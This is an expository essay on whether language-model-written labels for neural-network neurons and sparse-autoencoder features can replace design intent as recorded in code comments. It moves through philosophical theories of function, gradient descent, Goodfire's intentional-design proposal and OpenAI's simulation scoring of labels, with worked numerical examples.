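# Automated labels for neural network features as a substitute for design intent

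## What do names and comments tell a reader of code that trained weights do not?

A neural network turns an input, such as a text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by doing arithmetic with a very large set of stored numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, and the people who run it usually cannot say what any single part of the finished network does. Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to find out. Many of its tools now have a language model write a short description, or *label*, for each part, such as "names of rivers" or "closing brackets in computer code".

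A label looks much like a comment, the plain-language note that a programmer leaves in source code for later readers. Comments, names, specifications and the author's own memory are all records of *design intent*, meaning what a part's author meant it to do. Whether a label can replace a comment depends on what the comment is for, as a very small program can show.

```
# Free delivery from 50 euros up, as promised on the home page.
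def delivery_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 4.90
```

The function calculates the delivery fee a web shop adds to an order. A reader learns from its name which quantity it should return, and from the comment that the threshold is there because the fee has to match a public promise by the shop. The reader can also find a bug by comparing the comment with the code. "From 50 euros up" includes an order of exactly 50 euros, but the ">" on the third line excludes it, so the customer pays 4.90 euros.

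If someone renames the function "f", renames its input "x" and deletes the comment, the computer still runs it exactly as before. A reader can still work out that f returns 0 for any number above 50 and 4.90 for everything else, and could confirm this on a thousand inputs. But nobody could find the bug any more, because the bug was a departure from the function's purpose, and only the original names and comment recorded that purpose.

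Comments do this imperfectly. This one leaves out whether the order total includes tax and why the fee is 4.90. It may also be out of date. Perhaps the shop changed its offer last spring to "orders over 50 euros", and a programmer updated the code but forgot the comment. The code would then be right and the comment wrong, but a reader couldn't tell that from the file alone. Still, a reader who notices the mismatch can ask which is right, and that question has an answer that a colleague probably knows.

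### What the author knows and the documents leave out

A better comment could never have captured all of that colleague's knowledge, according to the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity, in this sense, can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

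Naur listed three abilities of such a programmer that the documents cannot replace. She can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world affairs it helps to handle. She can justify why each part is as it is. And when someone asks for a change, she can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. If the web shop starts to sell gift cards, the programmer who wrote the delivery function probably knows at once whether a gift card should count towards the 50 euros, though she never wrote it down and may never have thought about it. Naur held that this last ability could not be put into rules even in principle, because it rests on recognising similarities between situations, and people cannot state the criteria for those similarities, just as they cannot for the likeness of two faces or two wines.

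His main evidence comes from a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group wrote a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full documentation, the annotated program text, written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The first group spotted these cases instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

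Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that reviving the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". His evidence is too limited to establish this. He reported a couple of cases, from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and had no comparison group. The compiler case shows that one set of documents was inadequate for one group of readers, but not that any documents would be. The stronger claim rests on the philosophical argument about similarity. It still had defenders in 2011, when a re-appraisal by Barn and Clark proposed basing software design on the idea of a theory instead of the usual methods and notations. This section needs only the weaker claim that a comment is a partial record of an understanding somebody once had, and that a reader who finds it inadequate can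 sometimes ask that person.

### Recovering a design from undocumented code

Companies often run old programs whose authors have left or retired and whose documentation is missing or wrong, so other programmers have had to write explanations afterwards. These explanations are the closest human precedent for automated feature labels.

Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross defined the terms for such work in a 1990 taxonomy, whose definitions survive in the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology*. Reverse engineering is the analysis of a system to identify its components and their relations, and to represent the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. Redocumentation produces an equivalent view of the same material for human readers. Design recovery adds "domain knowledge, external information, and deduction or fuzzy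 reasoning" to what an analyst can observe in the system. For the stripped function f, redocumentation yields "returns 0 above 50, otherwise 4.90". Design recovery yields "delivery fee with a free-delivery threshold", which requires knowing how web shops behave. That description might also be false, since the same four lines could compute a bank charge. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, the designs that an analyst recovers may not be the original ones, "even if there were any explicit ones".

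In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (1993), Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster named the problem of discovering the human concepts in a program and attaching each to the code that carries it out. Their example is a line of code that checks whether a seat is available and, if so, books it for a customer. Describing the line as "reserves an airline seat" uses terms from human life, and nothing in the program's arithmetic connects it to airlines. The researchers argued that no algorithm can assign concepts with complete confidence once the concepts go beyond generic operations such as sorting and searching. An analyst has to gather evidence until a guess becomes convincing.

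They illustrated this with real code, a block of data declarations from a window system written in C. Their imagined analyst knows how a debugger stops a running program at a chosen point: it saves the instruction stored there, puts an interrupt in its place and later restores the original. He sees variables named "brkpts", "brkat" and "nbrkpts", and guesses that they belong to this mechanism. To check, he searches for functions that use them, finds "set_brkpt" and "restore_brkpt", and reads their source. In another version, he is unsure where the program keeps the saved instructions until he reaches a variable with the comment "Bytes to be restored at bkpts", which makes him nearly certain that they are kept there.

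Biggerstaff and colleagues also built an assistant, DM-TAO, that proposed concepts by itself. It scanned code for clues and passed them through a small network of weighted links, in which people had stored knowledge of the subject area. The idea of automatic labelling is therefore old. But DM-TAO was still a laboratory prototype, while several companies were using the group's simpler search and display tools on programs of up to 220,000 lines.

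The precedent relies on names and comments, which trained weights lack. Biggerstaff and colleagues observed that a person who meets a large unfamiliar program starts by reading the comments and the names of data and functions. The analyst in the debugger example does little else until the final check. These clues record part of the programmer's design intent, and the analyst uses them to recover more of it. The programmer meant "brkat" to hold the locations of breakpoints, and that intention determines whether a guess about the name is right.

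### How a network gets its weights

The developers of a neural network choose its architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its components), its training data, and its objective, which is a formula that measures the network's error. For a language model, the error is typically larger the less probability the model gave to the word that came next in a text.

Gradient descent does the rest. It starts from weights that are more or less random, runs the network on some examples and computes the error, L. For each weight w it then calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error would rise if w rose a little, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

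w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. If the slope for some weight is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. The procedure adjusts every weight this way, repeatedly, on fresh examples. Developers can log every change, but the log would resemble a program's revision history in which every change has the same stated reason, that the error went down.

Developers have intentions for the network as a whole and for its architecture, but not for each neuron. Nobody decided what neuron 2,760 in a given layer is for, though whether it could still have a function depends on one's theory of function. Even Goodfire, an interpretability company that wants developers to steer training far more closely, rejects in *intentional design* the idea that this means writing networks by hand.

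Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out how odd this result is in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any run perfectly and can change any number inside the network to see what happens. Yet this access doesn't by itself let them understand the network, because the quantities that would explain its behaviour aren't written in the weights. Researchers have to propose those quantities and test them. The reader of f was in a similar position, knowing the whole rule but nothing about the shop, though f had one rule and a network has billions of weights.

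### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Labelling the parts of a network requires first deciding what the parts are. The obvious candidate is the *neuron*, a computing unit that outputs a single number for a given input. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3, the sum is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. This function leaves positive values unchanged, so the neuron's output, called its *activation*, is also 0.7. *NeuronScope* (2026), a recent labelling method, writes the activation of neuron n on an input text x as a_n(x). When the activation is high, the neuron "fires".

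A *layer* is a group of neurons that all take in the same numbers and pass on their results. A layer of three neurons might produce the list (0.8, 0.8, 0). Real layers are much larger. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons across all its layers, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explainer from 2023, describes one in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle to the first attempts to reverse-engineer an image network piece by piece.

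*Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting unrelated concepts share neurons. It is a proposed cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 then fires for both cats and chairs, so it looks polysemantic to anyone who studies it alone.

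Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairing them adds no capacity, but a hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs. But concepts can be confused when they share neurons. If a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, and someone who sees only which neurons are firing cannot rule out bread. The arrangement is therefore useful when the concepts that share neurons rarely appear together. Superposition has guided much of the field's work, though Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped propose it, now disputes it in an essay quoted at length in *I Can See Everything* (October 2026).

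On this hypothesis, the natural unit to label is a pattern across neurons. A *feature* is a direction in a layer's activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. In the toy layer, "cat" is the direction (1, 1, 0), and the activations (0.8, 0.8, 0) contain it at strength 0.8. In a well-known real example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when they boosted this feature, Claude worked the bridge into its answers no matter how irrelevant it was.

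To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 1, 0) for cat, (1, 0, 1) for chair and (0, 1, 1) for bread. If the layer produces (1.5, 0.9, 0.6), the SAE can rewrite this as 0.9 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 0, 1), which is cat at 0.9, chair at 0.6 and no bread. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately using few directions. Using few matters because a real dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, so many different sums would give nearly the same activations.

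Labelling tools work on both neurons and SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in one common type of layer describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

The toy dictionary came with the words "cat" and "chair", but the entries in a real SAE are only lists of numbers, as anonymous as f. A dictionary may hold far too many entries for people to name by hand, so researchers automate the labeling. When Goodfire trained an SAE on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, it used an automated pipeline to write the labels. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes these labels as high-quality and human-readable.

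Suppose such a pipeline labels neuron 2,760 "delivery charges and shipping offers". The proposal under test is that this label, written by a model, can serve the same purpose as the comment the web shop's programmer left. A reader could then use it to learn what the neuron should do and why it is there, and to notice when it goes wrong.

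## Can a part that nobody designed be for something?

The web shop's comment answered more than one question about the delivery function, and a reader may want any of the same answers about a neuron. Take an invented neuron in a language model and call it N. N fires after plural nouns, and its output makes "are" a more probable next word. After "The keys", for example, N has an activation of 0.9 and the model gives "are" a probability of 0.30. With N switched off, the probability is 0.20. Someone who asks what N is for could be asking four things:

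- When does N respond?
- What does its output change?
- Why did training produce it?
- What would count as its going wrong?

The four questions are what a part responds to, what effect it has, where it came from and what counts as a fault. For the delivery function, anyone can answer the first two by running the code. The comment gave the function's origin and a public promise of what it would do, and that promise provided a standard for judging faults.

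Answering one question often leaves the others open. A part can respond to something even if the rest of the network doesn't use the response. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Showing that a network uses some information requires an intervention, such as switching N off.

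Knowing everything that activates a part and everything it affects still isn't enough to determine whether it has malfunctioned. Suppose N also fires after "news", making the model more likely to write "The news are". N could be a detector of plural nouns that has made an error, or a detector of nouns ending in "s" that has worked perfectly. More recordings of N's activations won't show which, because both descriptions fit the recordings equally well.

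Researchers who study animal behaviour have long kept such questions apart. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's essay on its plans for training, cites the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions, which concern a behaviour's immediate causes, its development in the individual, its survival value and its evolution. Goodfire brings them up because training updates end before a finished model produces any text, so those updates can explain the model's behaviour only as part of its history. None of Tinbergen's questions is directly about faults, but some philosophers try to answer questions about faults by appealing to history.

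### Intention, selection and causal role

The obvious way to find out what a part of an artefact is for is to ask whoever put it there. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), imagined someone pointing at the upright piece of a sundial and asking why it is there. He thought "Because it casts a shadow that shows the time" was a good reply, since it gives the maker's reason. He then supposed instead that the upright piece was a stone that fell onto a zodiac mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people had told the time by it for centuries. Cummins allowed that showing the time is the stone's function, because regular use can give a thing a function. But the stone's shadow does not explain why it is there.

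If a part's function is what its designer intended it to do, N has no function, because no developer planned it. This is normal for parts of deep networks. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) observes that they take on specialised roles during training, often ones the designers didn't foresee. One of his examples is a group of curve-detecting neurons in an image network, which nobody had designed as a module.

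Theories of *selected effects* explain a part's function by its history instead. In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright proposed roughly that a thing's function is an effect of its presence that also explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make thumping sounds, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991, online since 2022), Karen Neander defended a version for biology, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection selected it.

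Ruth Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), gave a broader definition that also covers tools, words and customs. Put roughly, an item has the function F if it meets one of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, and it exists partly because they did.
- It is the product of a device whose own function is F, and which normally gets F done by making items of this kind.

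On either condition, a part can have a function that it cannot carry out. A can opener that won't open a can is still for opening cans, and a diseased heart is still for pumping. Millikan held that if stray molecules came together by chance into an exact copy of a living person, the copy's heart would pump but would have no function, because it has the wrong history. She accepted this odd result because she was offering a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, rather than summarizing how people use the word. Neander disagreed with this approach to definition and defended her own theory as conceptual analysis. Millikan's approach makes the question about N easier to state. The question is whether training is the same kind of process as selection, whatever people would ordinarily say about neurons.

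Cummins's own proposal defines function without reference to makers or history. He thought scientists mention functions to explain what a larger system can do. An assembly line can produce a car because each station does a simpler task and the stations work in a certain order. A station's function is the task that appears in this explanation. In his definition, x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of the capacity of s to ψ, if x can φ in s and A adequately explains the capacity of s to ψ partly by appeal to that ability of x. This is *causal-role function*. For N, s is the language model, ψ-ing is writing sentences whose verbs agree with their subjects, and φ-ing is raising the probability of "are" after plural nouns.

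The definition would be too generous if any analysis counted. The heart helps the circulatory system make its characteristic noise, but nobody wants to call that the heart's function. Cummins answered that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in type, so that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. By this standard, saying that the model writes "are" after plural nouns because neuron N makes it do so explains about as little as the analysis of the heart's noise. N has an interesting function only as one step in a longer account, in which, for example, other parts identify which noun is the subject.

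The three accounts give different verdicts on N and on three variations of it:

| Case | Designer's intention | Selected effects | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| N as training left it | No function | A function, if training counts as selection | A function |
| N after an edit sets its outgoing weights to zero | No function | Keeps its function and fails at it | No function |
| A copy of N that a random number generator happened to produce | No function | No function | A function |
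| A copy of N whose weights an engineer wrote by hand | A function | A function, derived from the engineer's purpose | A function |

The edited neuron bears most directly on whether a part can be faulty. On Cummins's account, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a part that loses the ability also loses the function. Millikan objected mainly that such accounts leave out purpose. She pointed out that clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but they aren't for making rain, and no cloud is defective.

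Cummins's account does allow for lapses. N might be able to raise the probability of "are" after plural nouns in general but fail to do so after "children". But the problem with "news" returns in another form, because whether this is a lapse depends on how we word the ability. If N's ability is to raise the probability of "are" after plurals ending in "s", then "children" falls outside it.

### Does gradient descent select?

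On the selected-effects theory, N would have a function without a designer if training gives it the right kind of history. The mathematics of a single weight shows to what extent training does this.

A language model gives each possible next word a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that N adds the amount v · a to the score for "are", where a is N's activation and v is the weight on the connection. Let p be the probability the model gives to "are", and let y be 1 if the next word in the training text really is "are" and 0 if it isn't. With the usual measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word, the slope for v is (p − y) · a. The update rule of gradient descent then becomes

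v_new = v + η · (y − p) · a

With η = 0.1, a = 0.9 and p = 0.3, a text that continues with "are" raises v by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063, and one that continues with "were" lowers it by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.027. If "are" follows 40% of the time, the average change is 0.4 × 0.063 − 0.6 × 0.027 = 0.009, so v rises on average until p reaches 0.4, the real frequency.

This looks much like Wright's formula. N raises the probability of "are" after plural nouns because doing so lowers the error. If "are" had rarely followed plural nouns in the training texts, v would have gone down. The weight depends on how useful its effect is, and the slope measures that usefulness directly. In natural selection, the evidence of a trait's usefulness is much cruder, because an animal can die for reasons unrelated to the trait.

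The slope for v shows what would happen if v alone changed, but the procedure changes every weight at each step. If another neuron also learns to raise the probability of "are", p goes up and the upward changes to v get smaller, so the final value of v depends partly on what the other neurons do. This seems a weak objection to the idea that a part can have a function, because natural selection also acts on whole organisms, whose traits depend on one another, and few people conclude from this that hearts have no function.

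A better objection is that nothing reproduces. Millikan's first condition requires copies of earlier items. Buller, a philosopher who compared theories of this family, gives a standard formula in which there was selection for a trait "over alternative items". But there were never any alternatives to N. The slope compares the actual value of v with slightly different values that no network ever had. Also, even when v is zero and N has no effect on "are", the update rule raises v whenever "are" follows more often than the model predicts. The first increase therefore can't be due to anything N did in the past. And as N gets better at its job, p approaches the real frequency and the increases shrink toward zero, whereas a successful trait in nature typically spreads.

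A defender can argue that v stays at its value because of its effect, since if something lowered v, p would fall below 0.4 and training would raise v again. Some philosophers accept a weaker historical theory, on which a part has a function if its past contributions help explain why it is still there, even if it never competed with other variants. N fits that theory fairly well, at least while training continues.

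The last difficulty is that by-products survive training. Raising the probability of "are" after "news" usually increases the error, but the same weight reduces the error after "keys", "dogs" and thousands of other nouns, so training keeps it. A selected-effects theorist can treat the response to "news" as biologists treat heart sounds, as a by-product of the useful effect. To do so, she has to know which texts raised v and which lowered it, but N's activations and final weights don't contain that information.

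Goodfire gives a slightly different example of unintended learning. The company took a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate, and calculated how training on it would affect each feature of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, it measured how closely the gradient lined up with the feature's direction, weighted the result by the feature's activation and averaged over the text. The update would strengthen features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also features with labels such as "encouraging and positive language" and "transitional phrases beginning with So". Goodfire regards these as irrelevant to what anyone wanted the model to learn. But they help to predict that particular text, so training to reduce prediction error selects for their effects too. If training has a selection history, that history can therefore give a part a function that its developers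 didn't want.

Millikan's second condition probably gives the best case for saying that N has a function, because it doesn't require N itself to have been copied. The training program is an artefact, and engineers keep using and copying such programs because the networks they produced earlier predicted text well. N is a product of the program, so it inherits a function from it. But that function, helping to lower the prediction error, is very broad, and every neuron in the network inherits the same one.

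Millikan claimed in 1989 that nothing in the actual world has interesting functions of Cummins's kind, which are causal roles within a system, without also having functions of the historical kind. Trained networks are full of parts with complicated causal roles. If those parts lack the right sort of history, her claim is no longer true.

### Whose purpose sets the standard?

A reader can't tell what to expect of N from a purpose as broad as "lower the error". In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate the difficulty with a story about a bank. A programmer trains a system to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. Later she retrains it on the money that each wrong decision costs the bank, and it begins to misclassify more loans, because avoiding expensive mistakes now matters more than avoiding cheap ones. The system has become a worse detector of defaults but may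 be no worse as a detector of costly defaults, so the count of its errors depends on which kind of detector it is.

In the last stage of the story, the programmer trains the system on the bank's overall financial health. It does very well, but she can no longer tell what it responds to in an application. She could say that it picks loans that are good for the bank. Cappelen and Dever compare this to a human adviser who makes excellent decisions and, when his employers ask for his method, says that he picks the loans that will improve the bank's finances. His employers would rightly feel that he was withholding something. He must be using some other property of the applications, and they wanted to know what it was. "N helps to lower the prediction error" leaves out the same kind of information.

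Cappelen and Dever also list three places where an AI system's purposes might come from. The purposes might derive from the designers' intentions, rest on whatever corresponds, for an AI system, to an organism's survival, or belong to the system and its users together. Cappelen and Dever were discussing a narrower question, what makes a state of a system count as applying a property to a thing, as in "Lucie is high risk", but the options also apply to neurons. They suggest preferring whichever option would give human interpreters the most knowledge, but admit that it is far from obvious which one that is.

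The choice makes a difference even to N, although N's weights are the same in each case. Suppose that 5% of the writers in the training texts use "are" after "news". The designers of the original model wanted it to predict text as people write it, and by that standard N does well if it helps to give "are" a probability of 5%. Now suppose a publisher builds the same model into a tool that corrects students' essays. If we count the tool and its users as one system, any push towards "The news are" is a fault. As for survival, developers tend to keep the models that sell, and a model's sales may depend on how well it predicts text, on how well it corrects essays, or on neither.

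### Why a mismatch counts against the label

Because a comment's content doesn't come from what the code does, it can show that the code is faulty. The shop's programmer took "from 50 euros up" from the home page, and she would have written those words whether or not she then typed the wrong symbol. A mismatch can therefore be evidence that the code is wrong, even if sometimes the comment is wrong instead.

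Automated labels are based on what N does rather than on what someone intended it to do. A tool collects texts on which N fires, has a model describe what they have in common, and scores the description by how well it predicts N's activations. If the label is "plural nouns" and N fires after "news", which is singular, the score goes down. "Nouns ending in s" does better. A longer label that listed every exception would score higher still, and a perfect one would describe everything that makes N fire, including mistakes. There would then be no mismatch between label and behavior to show that N was faulty.

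Elizabeth Anscombe described the underlying difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the detective's notes. The two lists might be identical. A comment normally works like the shopping list, and a label works like the detective's notes.

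A description inferred from studying a system has the same limit whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a programmer documents a stranger's code by reading it, her comment can't reveal a bug that she has faithfully described. Labels can still help find faults. A reader who sees the label "nouns ending in s" can guess that the model will have trouble with "news", test it and find the error. But she recognizes "The news are" as an error because she already knew English grammar.

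A label can also be read as a stronger claim about what a component represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside a model and for the thing in the input that the component stands for. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A vehicle is a part whose function is to carry information about something outside the system. If "plural nouns" gives N's content, then N is at fault when it fires on "news", because it misrepresents the word as a plural. If the label only summarizes what makes N fire, then "news" is an exception that the label missed. A score that compares the label with activations can't distinguish these cases, because the label and the activations are the same in both. Distinguishing them requires a theory of what determines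 content, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

Selected effects might provide the missing standard, because N's history is independent of its present behaviour. But that history may not be precise enough, which is a long-standing worry about biological cases. Cappelen and Dever recall Jerry Fodor's objection that a frog's evolution may not settle whether the frog represents flies or small dark flying things, if the two were always the same in its surroundings. The problem is slightly less severe for N. Its training texts presumably contained many sentences in which "is" follows "news", and each of them lowered v a little, so the history does count against firing there. It doesn't settle the matter for a rare word such as "kudos", which may never have come before a verb in the training texts. Even where the history does settle it, a labelling tool that examines only the finished network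 won't find the answer, because that requires going back to the training records.

Daniel Dennett's work suggests instead that a part can be for something without having a designer. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), he argued that a maker has no final authority over what an artefact is for. An interpreter should work out what the thing would be good at, as biologists do with organs, and may overrule the maker. His best-known illustration, from *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where people use it with a local coin that fits the slot equally well. Accepting the Panamanian coin was an error in the United States, but in Panama the error is accepting an American quarter, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

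Dennett's view weakens the argument from comments, because it shows that an independent standard can come from a part's job as well as from its maker. An interpreter could reason that a language model needs some way to make verbs agree with subjects, that N would be a useful part of that mechanism, and that N therefore goes wrong when it favours "are" after "The key to the cabinets". This criticism of N is valid and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

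Dennett's account doesn't support labels as tools now write them. His interpreter describes what a part would do if it did its job well, and treats some of what it actually does as error. Scoring labels by how well they match activations penalises this, so "subject-verb agreement" would lose to a clumsier phrase that fits N's mistakes. People also used the drinks machine for a known task and could be asked about it. They use whole language models for tasks too, but hardly anyone uses a single neuron for one.

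### Putting intent in beforehand

Goodfire proposes an approach it calls *intentional design*, in which developers would decide what the network should learn from each training example. Someone's intention would then come before the part.

With the pirate text, a tool might first break the update down into its effects on labelled features. A user would then give an instruction in ordinary language, such as to stop talking like a pirate. The tool would use the labels to find the matching features, and an algorithm would remove those changes from the update and leave the arithmetic in. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a written set of principles would watch every example and decide what the network should learn from it. Goodfire places the method between the extremes of accepting any network that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand.

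Such a procedure would leave something much closer to a comment, because somebody would give an instruction such as "Learn the arithmetic here and not the pirate speech" before the resulting weights existed. If the finished model answers users with "Ahoy", the instruction counts against the model, just as the home page counted against the delivery function. A log of updates would also better explain where a part came from, since it would contain reasons other than a fall in the error.

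The essay is Goodfire's own statement of its plans, which makes it hard to judge how much of this is possible today. Goodfire admits that the simplest method, deleting the pirate direction from the update, fails because the network finds another way to learn the same thing. The company asserts that other algorithms avoid this, but the main result it cites comes from a different technique, in which a small classifier detected when a model was making things up and served as the reward in further training. The developers ran the classifier on a frozen copy of the model so that the model in training couldn't learn to fool it. Goodfire reports that the model made things up less often and that the classifier still worked on it afterwards. The company describes its present techniques as able to shape "relatively simple behaviors".

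The intentions in these examples are also about behaviour, such as pirate speech or invented facts, rather than single parts. A developer who removes pirate speech from an update hasn't decided what N is for. Intentional design might some day include such decisions, since Goodfire hopes eventually to specify whole computations inside a network.

The proposal also depends on the labels it was supposed to improve on. The tool finds the pirate features by their automated labels, and Goodfire acknowledges that a component's meaning can drift during training. If a feature labelled "pirate speech" actually responded to anything about ships, the developers would remove what the model was learning about ships but log it as the removal of pirate speech.

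## How does a tool write and score a label?

A tool could label a ship feature "pirate speech" simply because the texts it collected for that feature all came from pirate stories. Most labelling tools do work from collected texts. They follow a procedure that a team at OpenAI published in May 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues. The team used GPT-4 to write and test labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. For each neuron, the procedure has four steps:

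1. Run many short texts through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every *token*, which is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit.
2. Give an *explainer model* the texts with the highest activations, with the activation written next to each token, and ask for a short label that describes what makes the neuron fire.
3. Give a *simulator model* the label and some new texts, without their activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on every token.
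4. Calculate how closely the predictions follow the real activations.

### Which texts the explainer gets

Later accounts give different numbers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a pool of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, from which the explainer got the top five. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 texts and the top 20. In both accounts, the explainer got fewer than one text in 2,000.

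A label written this way describes the text that activates the neuron most strongly. Suppose neuron 2,760 fires most strongly on offers of free delivery and more weakly on text about a midwife delivering a baby. The top texts will all be about shipping, so the explainer will write "delivery charges and shipping offers" without having received any text about midwives. A reader can check for this in the data OpenAI released for each neuron, which also include texts from several ranges of activation and a completely random sample.

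According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues used the texts that activated each neuron most strongly because they found that the explainer did better with those than with random ones. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may give the explainer nothing to describe.

The explainer must also write a short explanation for every neuron. OpenAI acknowledged that this is a limitation, since some neurons may behave in ways that nobody could describe briefly, or may respond to a single concept that people have no word for.

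### The simulation score

Suppose the simulator gets the label "delivery charges and shipping offers" and the text "Enjoy free delivery today". Activations are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Enjoy | free | delivery | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The *simulation score* is the correlation between the two rows. With a for the real activations, s for the predicted ones and a bar for an average, it is

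r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Both rows average 2.5. The top of the fraction is 47, and the two sums below it are 43 and 57, so the score is 47 / √(43 × 57), or about 0.95. A perfect prediction would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron would score around 0. In practice, tools calculate the score over many texts at once.

Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 10, 90 and 0 would have scored the same. Large activations also affect the score much more than small ones. If the simulator had predicted 0, 0, 8 and 0, the score would have been 0.97, even though the label would have missed the neuron's response to "today". A label could likewise miss the midwives in the earlier example and still score well.

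The score depends as much on the test texts as on the formula. On random texts, a neuron may fire too rarely for the correlation to be informative. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, using a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. These scores were higher, but they are less representative of ordinary text, in which strong activations are rare.

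A label can be too broad and still get a high simulation score. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop", but its label is "the word stop". If the feature fires in most of the test texts, the simulator can predict a high activation on every "stop" and nearly always be right. Random texts would rarely expose the mistake, because few of them contain the word. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source labelling tools, raised this objection to simulation scoring.

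The calculation uses nothing about what the neuron does to the network's output. Bills and colleagues had a second measure that does. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities changed. They then compared this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

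If the predictions shift the output by 0.002 and the average shifts it by 0.010, the score is 0.8. An error in the predictions now matters only to the extent that it changes the model's output. But the label still describes only what makes the neuron fire, and the score takes a lot of computation. The team mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

### What the first scores were

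OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI, just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. In layer 10, the average was 0.147 on the top-and-random measure. At that score, the predictions account for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation (the square of the correlation). Scores were lower still in deeper layers and fell sharply when the team tried the method on larger models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) reported discouraging results for the top 0.6% of neurons, so even the high scores may be less reassuring than they look.

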